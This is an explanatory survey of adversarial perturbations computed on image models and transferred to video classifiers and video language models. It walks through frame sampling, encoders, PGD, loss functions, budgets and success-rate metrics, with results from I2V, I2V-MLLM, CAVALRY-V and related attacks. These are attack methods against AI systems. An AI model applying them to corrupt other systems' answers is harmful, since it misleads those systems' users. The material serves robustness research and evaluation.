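# Transfer of adversarial perturbations from image models to video language models

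## Video language models, image encoders and adversarial perturbations

A video language model describes a video or answers questions about it. Many of these models pick out a handful of frames, run each one separately through a vision encoder (a network that turns an image into lists of numbers called feature vectors) and pass the results to a language model together with the user's question. The encoder usually comes from earlier work on still images because, as Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) explain in *Video-ChatGPT*, captioned video is scarce and training on it from scratch takes a lot of computing.

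An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values that an attacker computes to make a model fail on an input that still looks normal to a person. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, presented what they call the first such attack on video language models. In their main experiments, they assumed full access to the model under attack. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, did not assume this access. Their attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which is an image-input model (a multimodal language model that takes still images). The attacker then gives the perturbed video to the victim model, a video language model whose weights the attacker does not use. Transfer is the effect that carries over from the surrogate to the victim.

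### From a video file to an answer

Take a ten-second clip of a man playing a guitar, 300 frames long, and the question "What is the man doing?"

The victim model first discards most of the clip's frames. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this step as a function that selects k frames out of N, with k much smaller than N. They note that some models space the frames evenly, some look for scene changes, and some use a learned importance score. Video-LLaMA, one of the victim models Huang and colleagues tested, reads at most 8 frames. An attacker who perturbs only some of the frames can therefore miss the ones the model selects. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 30 percent of the frames with the FMM method, an average of 2.67 of the 8 frames Video-LLaMA selected were perturbed.

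Each selected frame then goes through the vision encoder. A common choice is CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to give an image and its description similar vectors. The "14" in the name is the width and height of each patch in pixels. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels therefore makes a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and the encoder returns one feature vector, or visual token, for each of the 256 patches. It processes every frame separately, and nothing in the computation up to this point involves time. This is why a perturbation computed on an image model could also affect a video language model.

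The models differ most in what they do next, when a temporal module combines the frames.

Video-ChatGPT, by Maaz and colleagues, averages the encoder's output for T frames of N patches each in two ways. Averaging over the patches of each frame gives T vectors, one per frame, and averaging over the frames at each patch position gives N vectors, one per position. The model keeps all T + N vectors, so 100 frames of 256 patches are reduced from 25,600 vectors to 356. Averaging over time, or temporal pooling, also weakens a perturbation that appears in only a few frames.

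*Video-LLaMA* (Zhang, Li and Bing, 2023) starts from the vision half of BLIP-2, an image-input model. This half consists of an encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, and a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of trained query vectors. Each query gathers information from the encoder's output, and the Q-Former returns one vector per query, regardless of how many vectors it receives. In BLIP-2, it compresses 256 visual tokens into 32, according to the supplement to *ST-LLM* (2024). Video-LLaMA adds a position code to each frame's vectors to preserve the frame order, then sends them all through a second Q-Former that produces a fixed number of vectors for the whole video. Video-LLaMA treats a single image as a one-frame video.

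Chat-UniVi clusters. Jin, Takanobu and colleagues (2023), in *Chat-UniVi*, first average each frame down to one vector and group similar frames into "events", by default one event for every 16 frames. Within an event they then group similar patches from all its frames and replace each group by its average. The grouping rule has no trained parameters. For each token z_i it computes a density from the K nearest neighbours,

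$$\rho_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z_k \in \mathrm{KNN}(z_i)} \lVert z_k - z_i\rVert^2\right),$$

and a distance δ_i to the closest token of higher density. Tokens for which the product of the two is large become cluster centres, and every other token joins the nearest centre. A plain background can collapse into one token while the guitar keeps several. After three rounds of merging, with 64, 32 and 16 clusters, a single image takes up 112 tokens, against 256 in the image-input model LLaVA.

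Later designs compress video into fewer tokens. *xGen-MM-Vid (BLIP-3-Video)* (2024) describes a model that reads 8 evenly spaced frames and encodes each separately with SigLIP, another single-image encoder. A resampling module reduces the resulting 8 × 729 = 5,832 tokens to 8 × 128 = 1,024, and a temporal encoder reduces those to between 16 and 128 for the whole video. The model in *REVEAL* (2025) still starts with CLIP ViT-L/14, the same type of encoder that Video-ChatGPT used two years earlier. It passes the frame features through a two-layer transformer and then a 12-layer Q-Former, which uses eight queries for each of two parallel streams ("slow" and "fast") to produce 16 tokens.

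The last two components are the projector and the language model. The projector maps visual features into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. In Video-ChatGPT it is a single linear layer; in models of the BLIP-2 family, the Q-Former does most of this mapping. The language model receives the projected vectors along with the question's tokens and generates an answer. It has no other access to the video, so if the vectors for the guitar clip resemble those of a man holding a fish, it can correct the mistake only by guessing from the wording of the question.

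### The encoders in the victim models

Four of the victim models that recur in this literature have encoders whose origin is clear.

| Victim model | Vision encoder | Training of the encoder on video | First trained on images? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | CLIP ViT-L/14, as adapted in LLaVA | None; frozen | Yes | Maaz and colleagues |
| Video-LLaMA | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 with BLIP-2's Q-Former | None; frozen | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
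| Chat-UniVi | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen in stage one; stage two tunes the language model and the projection | Yes | Jin and colleagues |
| VideoChat | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 with a Q-Former | Light training of a few added layers | Yes, with some added video components | *From Seconds to Hours* (2024), Maaz and colleagues |

The VideoChat row is based on secondary sources, which agree on the encoder. *From Seconds to Hours*, a survey of models for long video, lists it as EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, and *REVEAL* lists it as BLIP-2's ViT-G/14, which is the same network.

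Three more victim models are harder to classify by image encoder. Huang and colleagues attack LLaVA-NeXT-Video without naming its encoder. Zhang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5 as black boxes, and their description of the attack in *CAVALRY-V* doesn't name either model's encoder. However, their surrogate is the one-billion-parameter version of InternVL-2.5, so the result on the larger InternVL-2.5 tests transfer within one model family.

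The table also affects how to interpret "transfer". Huang and colleagues use BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 as their main surrogates, and *ST-LLM* notes that InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 start from BLIP-2. Video-LLaMA contains BLIP-2's frozen vision half. An attacker who computes perturbations on BLIP-2 to attack Video-LLaMA is therefore using the victim's own encoder, though this alone does not show how much of the transfer the overlap explains.

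### The budget

Write the clean video as V and the perturbed one as V + δ. The usual limit on δ is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which says that no single value in the video may change by more than ε. A pixel has three values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, and ε is the perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues in *CAVALRY-V* and Li and colleagues all set it to 16, about 6 percent of the full range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136.

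This limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every value of every frame by the full 16 and stay within budget. Li and colleagues wanted sparser changes, so they added a penalty on the length of the perturbation in each frame (the square root of the summed squares), summed over all frames. They also restricted the attack to selected frames. A budget of 16 can therefore describe a video with every frame altered or one with most frames left clean, and comparing attacks requires both ε and the frame coverage (the share of the victim model's input frames that are perturbed).

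A perturbation with a budget of 16 may still be visible. Huang and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 32 and observed that the perturbation becomes more noticeable as the budget grows. They chose 16 as a compromise, and earlier attacks on video models had used the same value.

### Projected gradient descent

To find a good δ within the budget, most of these attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that should go down as the attack improves; the similarity between the features of the clean and the perturbed frame will do. The surrogate model's gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower L. The attacker moves every value one step in the helpful direction and cuts back whatever has left the budget:

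$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

Here α is the step size. To increase L, the attacker changes the minus sign to a plus. Another clip keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255.

With ε = 16 and α = 1, a red value of 120 might start at a random offset of +2, which makes it 122. If the gradient there is +0.0004, raising the value would make the features slightly more similar, so the attack lowers the offset to +1. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a gradient of +40 would produce the same step. If the sign stays the same, the offset reaches −16 after 18 steps and the value is 104. Step 19 would take the offset to −17, but clipping returns it to −16. If changes elsewhere in the frame flip the sign at step 30, the offset rises to −15 and can keep rising. Huang and colleagues run 50 steps of size 1,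 more than the 32 needed to cross the whole range from −16 to +16, and found that gains tailed off beyond 50. Li and colleagues run 1,000 steps.

The random start matters for losses of this kind. When δ is zero the clean and perturbed features are identical, their similarity is at its maximum, and the gradient there is zero, so the sign rule has nothing to follow. (The printed algorithm in *FMM-Attack* starts from zero with squared-difference losses, which have the same flat spot. A working version presumably gets off it through a small offset or numerical noise.)

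Why use the sign at all? For a small change, the loss moves by roughly the sum of gradient times change over all the values. If each change may be at most ε in size, the largest possible movement comes from spending the full ε on every value, in the direction its gradient indicates, and it equals

$$\epsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_j}\right|.$$

A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each one may have a tiny effect, but the attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. The formula holds only for small changes, so PGD takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

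Repeating this optimisation for every video is slow, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for long clips. *CAVALRY-V* instead trains a separate network that produces a perturbation directly from the frames. The perturbation budget is the same, but the slow optimisation happens only once, when that network is trained.

### What the attack pushes on, and what the attacker knows

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, and the choice of loss determines which part of the model the attacker needs.

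A feature attack pushes on the encoder's output. Huang and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For this part of the attack the attacker needs only an encoder. No question enters the calculation, so one perturbed video can serve against any question. (Their full method also uses the projector's features and, for some surrogates, captions built from the questions and the correct answers.)

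Some attacks target the model's output text. *CAVALRY-V* includes a loss that grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to the correct answer. If the surrogate gives the correct word "guitar" a probability of 0.8 on the clean clip, the loss for that word is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22; a perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.1 raises the loss to about 2.30. To use this loss, the attacker has to supply a question and an answer, and backpropagate from the words through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues combine this loss with feature losses. Li and colleagues take an intermediate approach, targeting both the video features and the language model's last hidden state, the internal vectors used to predict each word.

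An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make the model give the output the attacker chose. This is much harder because many answers about the guitar clip would be wrong, but only a few would mean "a dog is running on a beach". Li and colleagues' untargeted attack pushes the video's features away from those of the clean video. To make the attack targeted, they instead pull the features towards those of a second video that shows the desired content.

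An attack is white-box if the attacker uses the victim model's own weights and gradients to compute the perturbation, and black-box if not, even when the weights are public. *CAVALRY-V* counts as black-box victims both commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface and open models that anyone can download but that the attacker does not use to compute the perturbation.

Perturbations computed on one video language model can be much less effective on another. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on Video-LLaMA that turned 64.14 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones. The same perturbations changed 11.62 percent of Chat-UniVi's correct answers to wrong ones. Copying the perturbation across the whole video, so that Chat-UniVi could not pick clean frames, raised this figure only to 14.94 percent.

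### Attack success rate

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR). The ASR is the share of the victim model's correct answers on the clean video that become wrong when the video is perturbed.

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{right on the clean video and wrong on the perturbed one}}{\text{right on the clean video}}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on clean videos. After the attack, it gets 30 of those 60 wrong, but by luck it gets 5 of the other 40 right. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30/60, or 50 percent, while accuracy falls 25 points, from 60 to 35 percent. The ASR is therefore twice the drop in accuracy, though both describe the same attack.

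The ASR does not count questions that the model answers wrongly on the clean video but correctly on the perturbed one, and these are not negligible in real data. With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, Huang and colleagues report an ASR of 48.39 percent on Chat-UniVi, whose clean accuracy was 60.89 percent. If no answers had changed from wrong to right, accuracy would have dropped to 31.4 percent. They report 34.72 percent, so about 3 questions in every 100 changed from wrong to right.

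Attack success rate (ASR) can seriously overstate the damage from weak attacks, because it counts right answers that become wrong but ignores wrong answers that become right. On MSRVTT-QA, FMM perturbations computed on Chat-UniVi have an ASR of 32.50 percent against Video-LLaMA, yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.42 percent to 32.03, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The answers, or the grading of them, seem to change under any small disturbance, and such changes should not count as damage. On MSVD-QA, attacks that left accuracy no lower than on clean video still have ASRs of roughly 8 to 21 percent, depending on the victim model. Such changes could therefore account for much of the 18.22 percent average ASR that Huang and colleagues report at a perturbation budget of 2. The averages of 40.66 percent at a budget of 8, 57.98 at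 16 and 69.79 at 32 are well above the 8 to 21 percent range.

As a control, Li and colleagues tested random noise of similar size on Video-ChatGPT, using questions from ActivityNet-200, a collection of activity videos. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, noise lowered accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45. With GPT-4 as the judge, accuracy stayed at 0.33. The score on clean videos therefore differed more between judges than it did between clean and noisy videos under either judge. This matters because a language model grades the answers in most of this work. Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, which compares each answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match in meaning and 0 otherwise.

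Zhang and colleagues do not report an attack success rate (ASR) for *CAVALRY-V* because they consider answer-flipping too simple a measure. They instead report the drop in a victim model's score on MMBench-Video, a benchmark of clips from 30 seconds to 6 minutes long. Their main result is an average improvement of 22.8 percent over the best earlier attack. Because this figure is relative to another attack, it cannot be compared directly with the 57.98 percent ASR that Huang and colleagues report.

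## Perturbations made on image classifiers and used against video classifiers

The idea of using an image model as a stand-in for a video model predates attacks on video language models and comes from work on video classifiers. These networks give a clip one label from a fixed list of actions, such as "blowing glass" or "eating cake". The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compute a rough perturbation for each frame, then refined it by querying the victim model. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the Image-to-Video (I2V) attack, which computes the whole perturbation on image networks without querying the victim model.

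### Why image networks might be enough

Each frame of a video is an image, so an image network can process it and supply a gradient for every pixel value. A network trained on photographs may work less well on blurred or compressed frames. The bigger difficulty is that single frames have no labels, so the attacker can't lower the probability of the correct label and has to change the network's internal features instead.

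For that to help, video networks must compute features similar to those of image networks. Wei and colleagues compared the two sets of features on 400 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions. The supplement to the 2022 conference version of their paper gives cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.38 on clean clips, depending on the networks and the layer. They call this similar "to a certain extent". The values are low and hard to interpret. Two networks can compute the same pattern at different positions in their feature vectors, so a low cosine does not rule out shared features. But most of these features are never negative, so even unrelated ones would tend to have a cosine above zero.

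The attack itself provides more direct evidence that image and video features change together. As it lowered the similarity between clean and perturbed features in an image network, the same similarity fell in the video network. For the video networks SlowFast-101 and TPN-101, the two similarity curves had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 over 60 steps. However, the correlation doesn't measure how far the video features move, because two falling curves can correlate strongly even if one of them barely drops.

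The argument then has to get from frames to the whole video. If a network encodes frames separately and combines the results, changing every frame's features should change the combination, unless the changes cancel out. Many video classifiers instead use 3D convolutions, whose filters can span several neighbouring frames from the first layer on. Take a filter that covers three frames, with weights w, and look at a single pixel position. The perturbation changes its response from r to

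$$r' = r + w_{-1}\,\delta_{t-1} + w_0\,\delta_t + w_1\,\delta_{t+1}.$$

A temporal filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the previous frame from the next, so a perturbation that is the same in every frame adds nothing to the output. A filter with three equal weights averages the frames, so changes of opposite sign cancel out. An image network's gradient contains no information about either effect.

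Mixing frames early could therefore protect a network, but most video classifiers seem to get little protection from it because they depend mainly on what single frames show. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, tested this dependence with pairs of clips. Some pairs had the same frames in a different order, and others had the same motion but different colours and textures. They measured how strongly a network's features correlated between the two clips in each pair. Nearly all the single-stream networks trained on Kinetics-400 depended heavily on static content. I3D, which uses 3D convolutions, had about the same share of motion-related features as C2D, which uses ordinary 2D ones. The clearest exception was the branch of SlowFast that processes frames at a high rate.

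Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues*, used perturbations from the same image models to attack two kinds of video network: a 3D ResNet and TimeSformer, a transformer that alternates between attention across frames and attention within a frame. Perturbations made on DeiT-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 16 lowered the 3D ResNet's accuracy on Kinetics-400 from 60.5 to 44.7 percent. They lowered TimeSformer's accuracy only from 75.6 to 67.7 percent, although it is a transformer like DeiT-B.

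The attack cost TimeSformer about a quarter of its accuracy on Something-Something-v2, where it fell from 45.1 to 33.3 percent, compared with a tenth on Kinetics-400. Kowal and colleagues consider Something-Something-v2 a better test of motion, so the attack should have done less damage there if dependence on single frames were the whole explanation. TimeSformer's clean accuracy on Something-Something-v2 is low, so many of its correct answers may have been close calls that any attack could overturn.

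More optimisation on the surrogate can also hurt. A single large step on DeiT-B lowered TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 to 57.5 percent, ten points further than the 20 steps of PGD did. The extra steps probably exploit details of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. The choice of surrogate matters too: perturbations computed on CLIP's image encoder left TimeSformer at 70.7 percent, which makes CLIP the weakest surrogate in the comparison. (None of these victims contains CLIP, as several video language models do.)

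Naseer and colleagues got much stronger results by adding a small module, trained on video, to the image models. Their best attack cut TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 from 75.6 to 35.8 percent. But the module learned from the victim model's training data, so this result is weaker evidence of what an image network can do alone.

### The Image-to-Video attack

I2V treats every frame xⁱ separately and looks for the perturbation that minimises

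$$\mathrm{CosSim}\big(g_l(x^i+\delta),\; g_l(x^i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where g_l is the output of layer l of the image network. The attack starts from a tiny constant offset, which gets it off the flat spot at zero. It takes 60 steps with Adam, an optimiser that uses past gradients to set the size of each step, and cuts the result back to a budget of 16. The perturbed frames then go back into their original order.

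Wei and colleagues justify using the cosine with an argument about the classifier's last layer. The score for label y is the dot product W_y · g(x) of a weight vector and the features, and the two point in similar directions when the classifier is right. Suppose the features are (4, 0) and the weights for "playing guitar" are (1, 0), which gives a score of 4. If the attack turns the features to (0, 4), the score for "playing guitar" drops to 0 and the classifier picks a label with weights (0, 1) instead. The new label is whichever one fits the changed features, and the attacker doesn't choose it.

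This argument strictly covers only the layer just before the labels, while the attack works on much earlier layers. Wei and colleagues tried four depths in each image network and found that the middle ones transferred best. In ResNet-101, they used the second of four blocks. They motivate the attack with shared low-level features, but the lowest layers were not the best target. Perhaps later layers can compensate for a change in simple edges and colours, while the top layers of an image network are too closely tied to ImageNet's labels.

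The ensemble version adds up the cosines for N image networks,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{CosSim}\big(g_l^{\,n}(x^i+\delta),\; g_l^{\,n}(x^i)\big),$$

so that one perturbation has to work on all of them. The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16, all of them convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues attacked six video classifiers, built by giving each of three architectures (Non-local, SlowFast and TPN) a 3D ResNet backbone of either 50 or 101 layers. Non-local adds an operation that relates distant frames to one another, SlowFast processes the clip at two frame rates, and TPN combines features from several layers to capture actions at different speeds. The researchers trained all six from scratch on Kinetics-400, so any features the classifiers share with the surrogate image models can't come from copied ImageNet weights. They then fine-tuned the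 classifiers on UCF-101, a smaller dataset of 101 actions.

For each action, the test used one clip that all six victim models classified correctly before the attack, for a total of 400 clips from Kinetics-400 and 101 from UCF-101. Every mistake after the attack therefore counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) as defined above. The attack perturbed every frame that the victim models received as input.

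The ensemble of four surrogates reached an average attack success rate of 77.88 percent on Kinetics-400 and 65.68 percent on UCF-101. ResNet-101 alone did almost as well, with 75.00 and 62.04 percent. The other three surrogates scored between 54 and 58 percent on Kinetics-400 and between 36 and 43 percent on UCF-101. Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101 did best because the video models under attack are built on 3D versions of the same design.

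The I2V paper reports no control with random noise. However, its supplement lists success rates as low as 7 percent on Kinetics-400 for some older attacks computed on video networks, far below I2V's rates. This suggests that not just any small disturbance changes how these clips are classified.

No victim design was the hardest to fool on both datasets. On Kinetics-400 it was the 101-layer Non-local network, which the ensemble fooled on 65.00 percent of clips, but on UCF-101 the ensemble fooled that network on 71.28 percent. TPN-101 was fooled on 85.75 percent of clips on Kinetics-400 and 52.47 percent on UCF-101, the lowest rate in the UCF-101 test.

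I2V lost one comparison, on Kinetics-400, where a fine-tuned attack computed on TPN-101 beat the ensemble. Wei and colleagues suspected that this was because the image networks lacked information about motion.

### Adding time to an image-based attack

Two papers from 2023 tried to fill that gap while still computing gradients only on image networks.

Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, changed the loss in two ways. The "global" change blends frames. The attack takes two frames from anywhere in the clip, averages them, and pushes the features of the perturbed blend away from those of the clean blend:

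$$\mathrm{CosSim}\Big(g_l\big(\tfrac{x_i+x_j}{2}\big),\; g_l\big(\tfrac{x_i+\delta_i+x_j+\delta_j}{2}\big)\Big).$$

The gradient for one frame now also depends on another frame. The "local" change adds a term that lowers the similarity between neighbouring perturbed frames. Before adding it, Wang and colleagues checked that neighbouring frames that are similar to an image network are also similar to a video network. Over 400 clips, the similarities from each of the four image networks correlated with those from the video network TPN-101 at 0.91 or higher.

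They kept I2V's surrogates, victims, budget and choice of clips, and ran I2V again for comparison. These are the average success rates over the six victims, in percent:

| Surrogate | I2V re-run, Kinetics-400 | Wang and colleagues, Kinetics-400 | I2V re-run, UCF-101 | Wang and colleagues, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.83 | 62.25 | 39.43 | 45.87 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.79 | 79.58 | 61.23 | 68.82 |
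| SqueezeNet | 55.42 | 62.29 | 36.30 | 44.55 |
| VGG-16 | 56.42 | 69.50 | 36.63 | 46.70 |
| All four | 78.83 | 82.29 | 68.16 | 72.61 |

The gain is large for VGG-16 and modest for the ensemble. The ensemble's gain of 4.5 points on UCF-101 is less certain than VGG-16's gain of 13 points on Kinetics-400. Only 101 clips came from UCF-101, so one clip changes the result for each victim model by about one percentage point. The re-run of I2V also differed from the original by 2.5 points on average, and by 9 points for TPN-101.

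Most of the improvement came from blending frames. With VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, blending alone raised the success rate from 56.42 to 66.04 percent, while the term for neighbouring frames alone raised it only to 58.75 percent. With SqueezeNet on the same dataset, the neighbouring-frame term alone slightly lowered the rate.

Wang and colleagues also tested DenseNet-121, which does not share the victims' ResNet design, as a surrogate. Plain I2V computed on it had an average success rate of 81.69 percent on Kinetics-400, higher than with ResNet-101. A similar design may help, but it doesn't seem necessary.

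Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, set themselves a harder task: a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that should work on any video. They computed it from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and needed no video data at all. The pattern is 32 frames long and repeats until it covers the clip. To train frame n of the pattern, they add it to a photograph x and minimise

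$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),F(x+\delta^n)\big)+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\delta^n),F(x+\delta^{n+j})\big).$$

Here F gives the features of the image network, Sim is cosine similarity, and each η_k is random noise, which keeps the pattern from fitting the training photographs too closely. The first sum pushes the features of the perturbed photograph away from those of the original. The second adds neighbouring frames of the pattern to the same photograph and pushes the features of the results apart, as if they were consecutive frames of a video in which nothing moves. A filter that takes differences between frames would cancel a constant perturbation, but this pattern produces a strong false signal in it.

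With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the pattern had success rates of 79.31 percent on Kinetics-400 and 51.96 percent on UCF-101, compared with 65.90 and 30.48 percent for a universal version of I2V. Success rates stayed steady when Kim and colleagues shifted the pattern by up to eight frames.

These percentages may be too high by Wei and colleagues' standard. Kim and colleagues define success as a wrong label on the perturbed video, and do not say whether they removed clips that the victim models already misclassified. Average clean accuracy on Kinetics-400 was 71.4 percent. If they kept those clips and the perturbations corrected none of the wrong labels, 79.31 percent corresponds to an ASR of about 71 percent and the figure for universal I2V drops to about 52 percent, so there is still an improvement.

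### From labels to generated text

This work is now dated, because I2V and its two follow-ups used only convolutional surrogates, against victims built on 3D convolutional networks. A video language model is an easier victim in one respect, because its vision encoder often processes each frame separately, so no early filter can cancel the perturbation between frames. But much of the benefit of the 2023 methods may disappear for the same reason. A model that reads 8 frames spaced across a 300-frame clip never receives two adjacent ones, so making neighbouring frames look unrelated may achieve little.

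The larger differences between video classifiers and video language models come after the encoder. A video classifier has to pick one of its labels, and an attack succeeds if the label changes at all, even to a very similar action. Because a language model isn't limited to a fixed set of labels, it might answer "playing an instrument" instead of "playing guitar" after an attack, and whether that counts as wrong depends on the judge. The argument about W_y doesn't carry over directly either, because no single weight vector represents the whole correct answer. The model computes each word from the visual tokens, the question and the words it has already generated.

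The question determines which parts of the video the answer depends on. A perturbation that hides the guitar may cause a wrong answer to "What is the man playing?" without affecting the answer to "Is there a person in the room?" A classifier, by contrast, effectively answers the same question about every clip.

Unlike the classifiers, a video language model is given a question, and it can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. For example, when asked what the man is doing with the guitar, it can answer "playing it" without any usable video. If it got the right answer on the clean clip this way, no change to the pixels is likely to make it wrong, which lowers the highest possible ASR.

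Huang and colleagues think older attacks transfer poorly to video language models partly because of the missing link between video and text. In their tests on MSVD-QA, I2V averaged 35.80 percent against these models.

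## Attacks made on image-input multimodal models

Huang and colleagues ran I2V against four video language models, using CLIP's image encoder as the surrogate. Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, instead uses a whole image-input model (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4). This lets the attacker also target the projector, which prepares visual features for the language model. On MSVD-QA, I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2 as the surrogate had an average attack success rate of 57.98 percent, compared with 35.80 percent for I2V.

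*Image-based Multimodal Models as Intruders*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, first described the attack in January 2025. AAAI, a major AI conference, published the current version in March 2026, and some of its numbers differ from those in the first version.

### The three losses

The attack splits the video into short clips and takes the first frame of each clip as a key frame. Key frames make up 30 percent of all frames, so the 300-frame guitar video has 90. The attack runs PGD only on the key frames, then copies each key frame's perturbation to the rest of its clip.

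One loss targets the vision encoder. For K key frames with N patches each, the encoder returns K × N feature vectors. The attack averages these in the same two ways as Video-ChatGPT: over the patches of each frame, which gives K vectors, and over the frames at each patch position, which gives N vectors. If u_i is one of these averages on the clean frames and u′_i the same average on the perturbed frames, the loss is

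$$\mathcal{L}_V=\frac{1}{N+K}\sum_{i=1}^{N+K}\cos(u_i,\,u'_i).$$

The K per-frame averages summarise what each frame shows, so changing them should make the victim model misread individual frames. Changing the N averages over time is meant to damage the information that remains after a model pools its frames.

Damaging each frame's features separately may not be enough, because the changes can cancel when the features are averaged over time. For example, suppose one patch position has clean features (1, 0) in two frames. An attack on each frame separately might turn them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with its clean version, but their average, (0.6, 0), points in the same direction as the clean average. If the attack turns both into (0.6, 0.8), their average also has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the clean average. Including the averages over time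 in the attack's objective favours this outcome, because the gradient for one frame then depends on what the perturbation does in the others.

These averages, which Huang and colleagues call temporal features, contain no information about the order of events, since shuffling the frames leaves them unchanged. The loss also has no counterpart to Video-LLaMA's position codes or Chat-UniVi's grouping of frames into events.

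For the guitar clip, with 90 key frames and 256 patches per frame, the loss averages 346 cosines, about three quarters of which come from the averages over time. In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues also write the loss as the mean over the K vectors plus the mean over the N vectors. This second formula is not equivalent to the first, because it gives both groups equal weight however long the video is. It is unclear which formula the experiments used.

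Another loss targets the projector's output. With v_n for the vectors that the projector returns for the clean frames, v′_n for the perturbed ones and N₁ for their number, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{P_v}=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n=1}^{N_1}\cos(v_n,\,v'_n).$$

A change in the encoder's output has no effect if the projector discards it, and BLIP-2's Q-Former can discard a lot, since it compresses 256 visual tokens into 32. This loss function steers the perturbation towards changes that the projector keeps.

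The remaining loss targets the match between the picture and the words. GPT-4o-mini turns each question and its correct answer into a sentence, so that "What is the man doing?" and "eat" become "The man is eating." The Q-Former converts these captions into N₂ text vectors t_m, and the loss is the average cosine between every perturbed visual vector and every text vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{P_{v2t}}=\frac{1}{N_1N_2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_1}\sum_{m=1}^{N_2}\cos(v'_n,\,t_m).$$

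The losses on the encoder and the projector's output push features away from their clean values in any direction. The caption loss pushes them away from the correct answer but not towards any particular wrong one, so the attack is untargeted.

The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_V+\lambda_2\big(\mathcal{L}_{P_v}+\mathcal{L}_{P_{v2t}}\big)$$

with both weights set to 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling both weights would change nothing and only their ratio matters. The surrogate's language model plays no part in any of these losses. The attack damages what the victim's language model receives, and the wrong answer follows from that.

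The caption loss requires the attacker to know something about the correct answers. In these experiments, the captions came from the test, so the attack optimised each video against the same questions and answers that the judge later used to score the victim. A real attacker could watch the video and write a caption, but would not usually know what users were going to ask. The advantage of using captions from the test may be small, since the average ASR fell only from 49.36 to 48.34 percent when Huang and colleagues used the bare questions instead. But the bare questions also come from the test, so captions about some other part of the video would be a better check.

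### Results with BLIP-2 as the surrogate

Huang and colleagues attacked Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, using the validation sets of MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, two collections of questions about short videos. All four victims used the same language model, Vicuna-7B. The perturbation budget was 16, and PGD ran for 50 steps of size 1. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference, which is often a single word. (In their example, the reference is "play" and the judge accepts "The man is playing the guitar.")

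These are the results on MSVD-QA, in percent. The last column is the drop in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Victim model | ASR, I2V with CLIP | ASR, I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under I2V-MLLM | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 32.17 | 48.39 | 60.89 | 34.72 | 43.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 33.39 | 45.54 | 48.95 | 29.33 | 40.1 |
| VideoChat | 41.13 | 63.09 | 60.24 | 26.08 | 56.7 |
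| Video-LLaMA | 36.51 | 74.91 | 53.81 | 17.07 | 68.3 |
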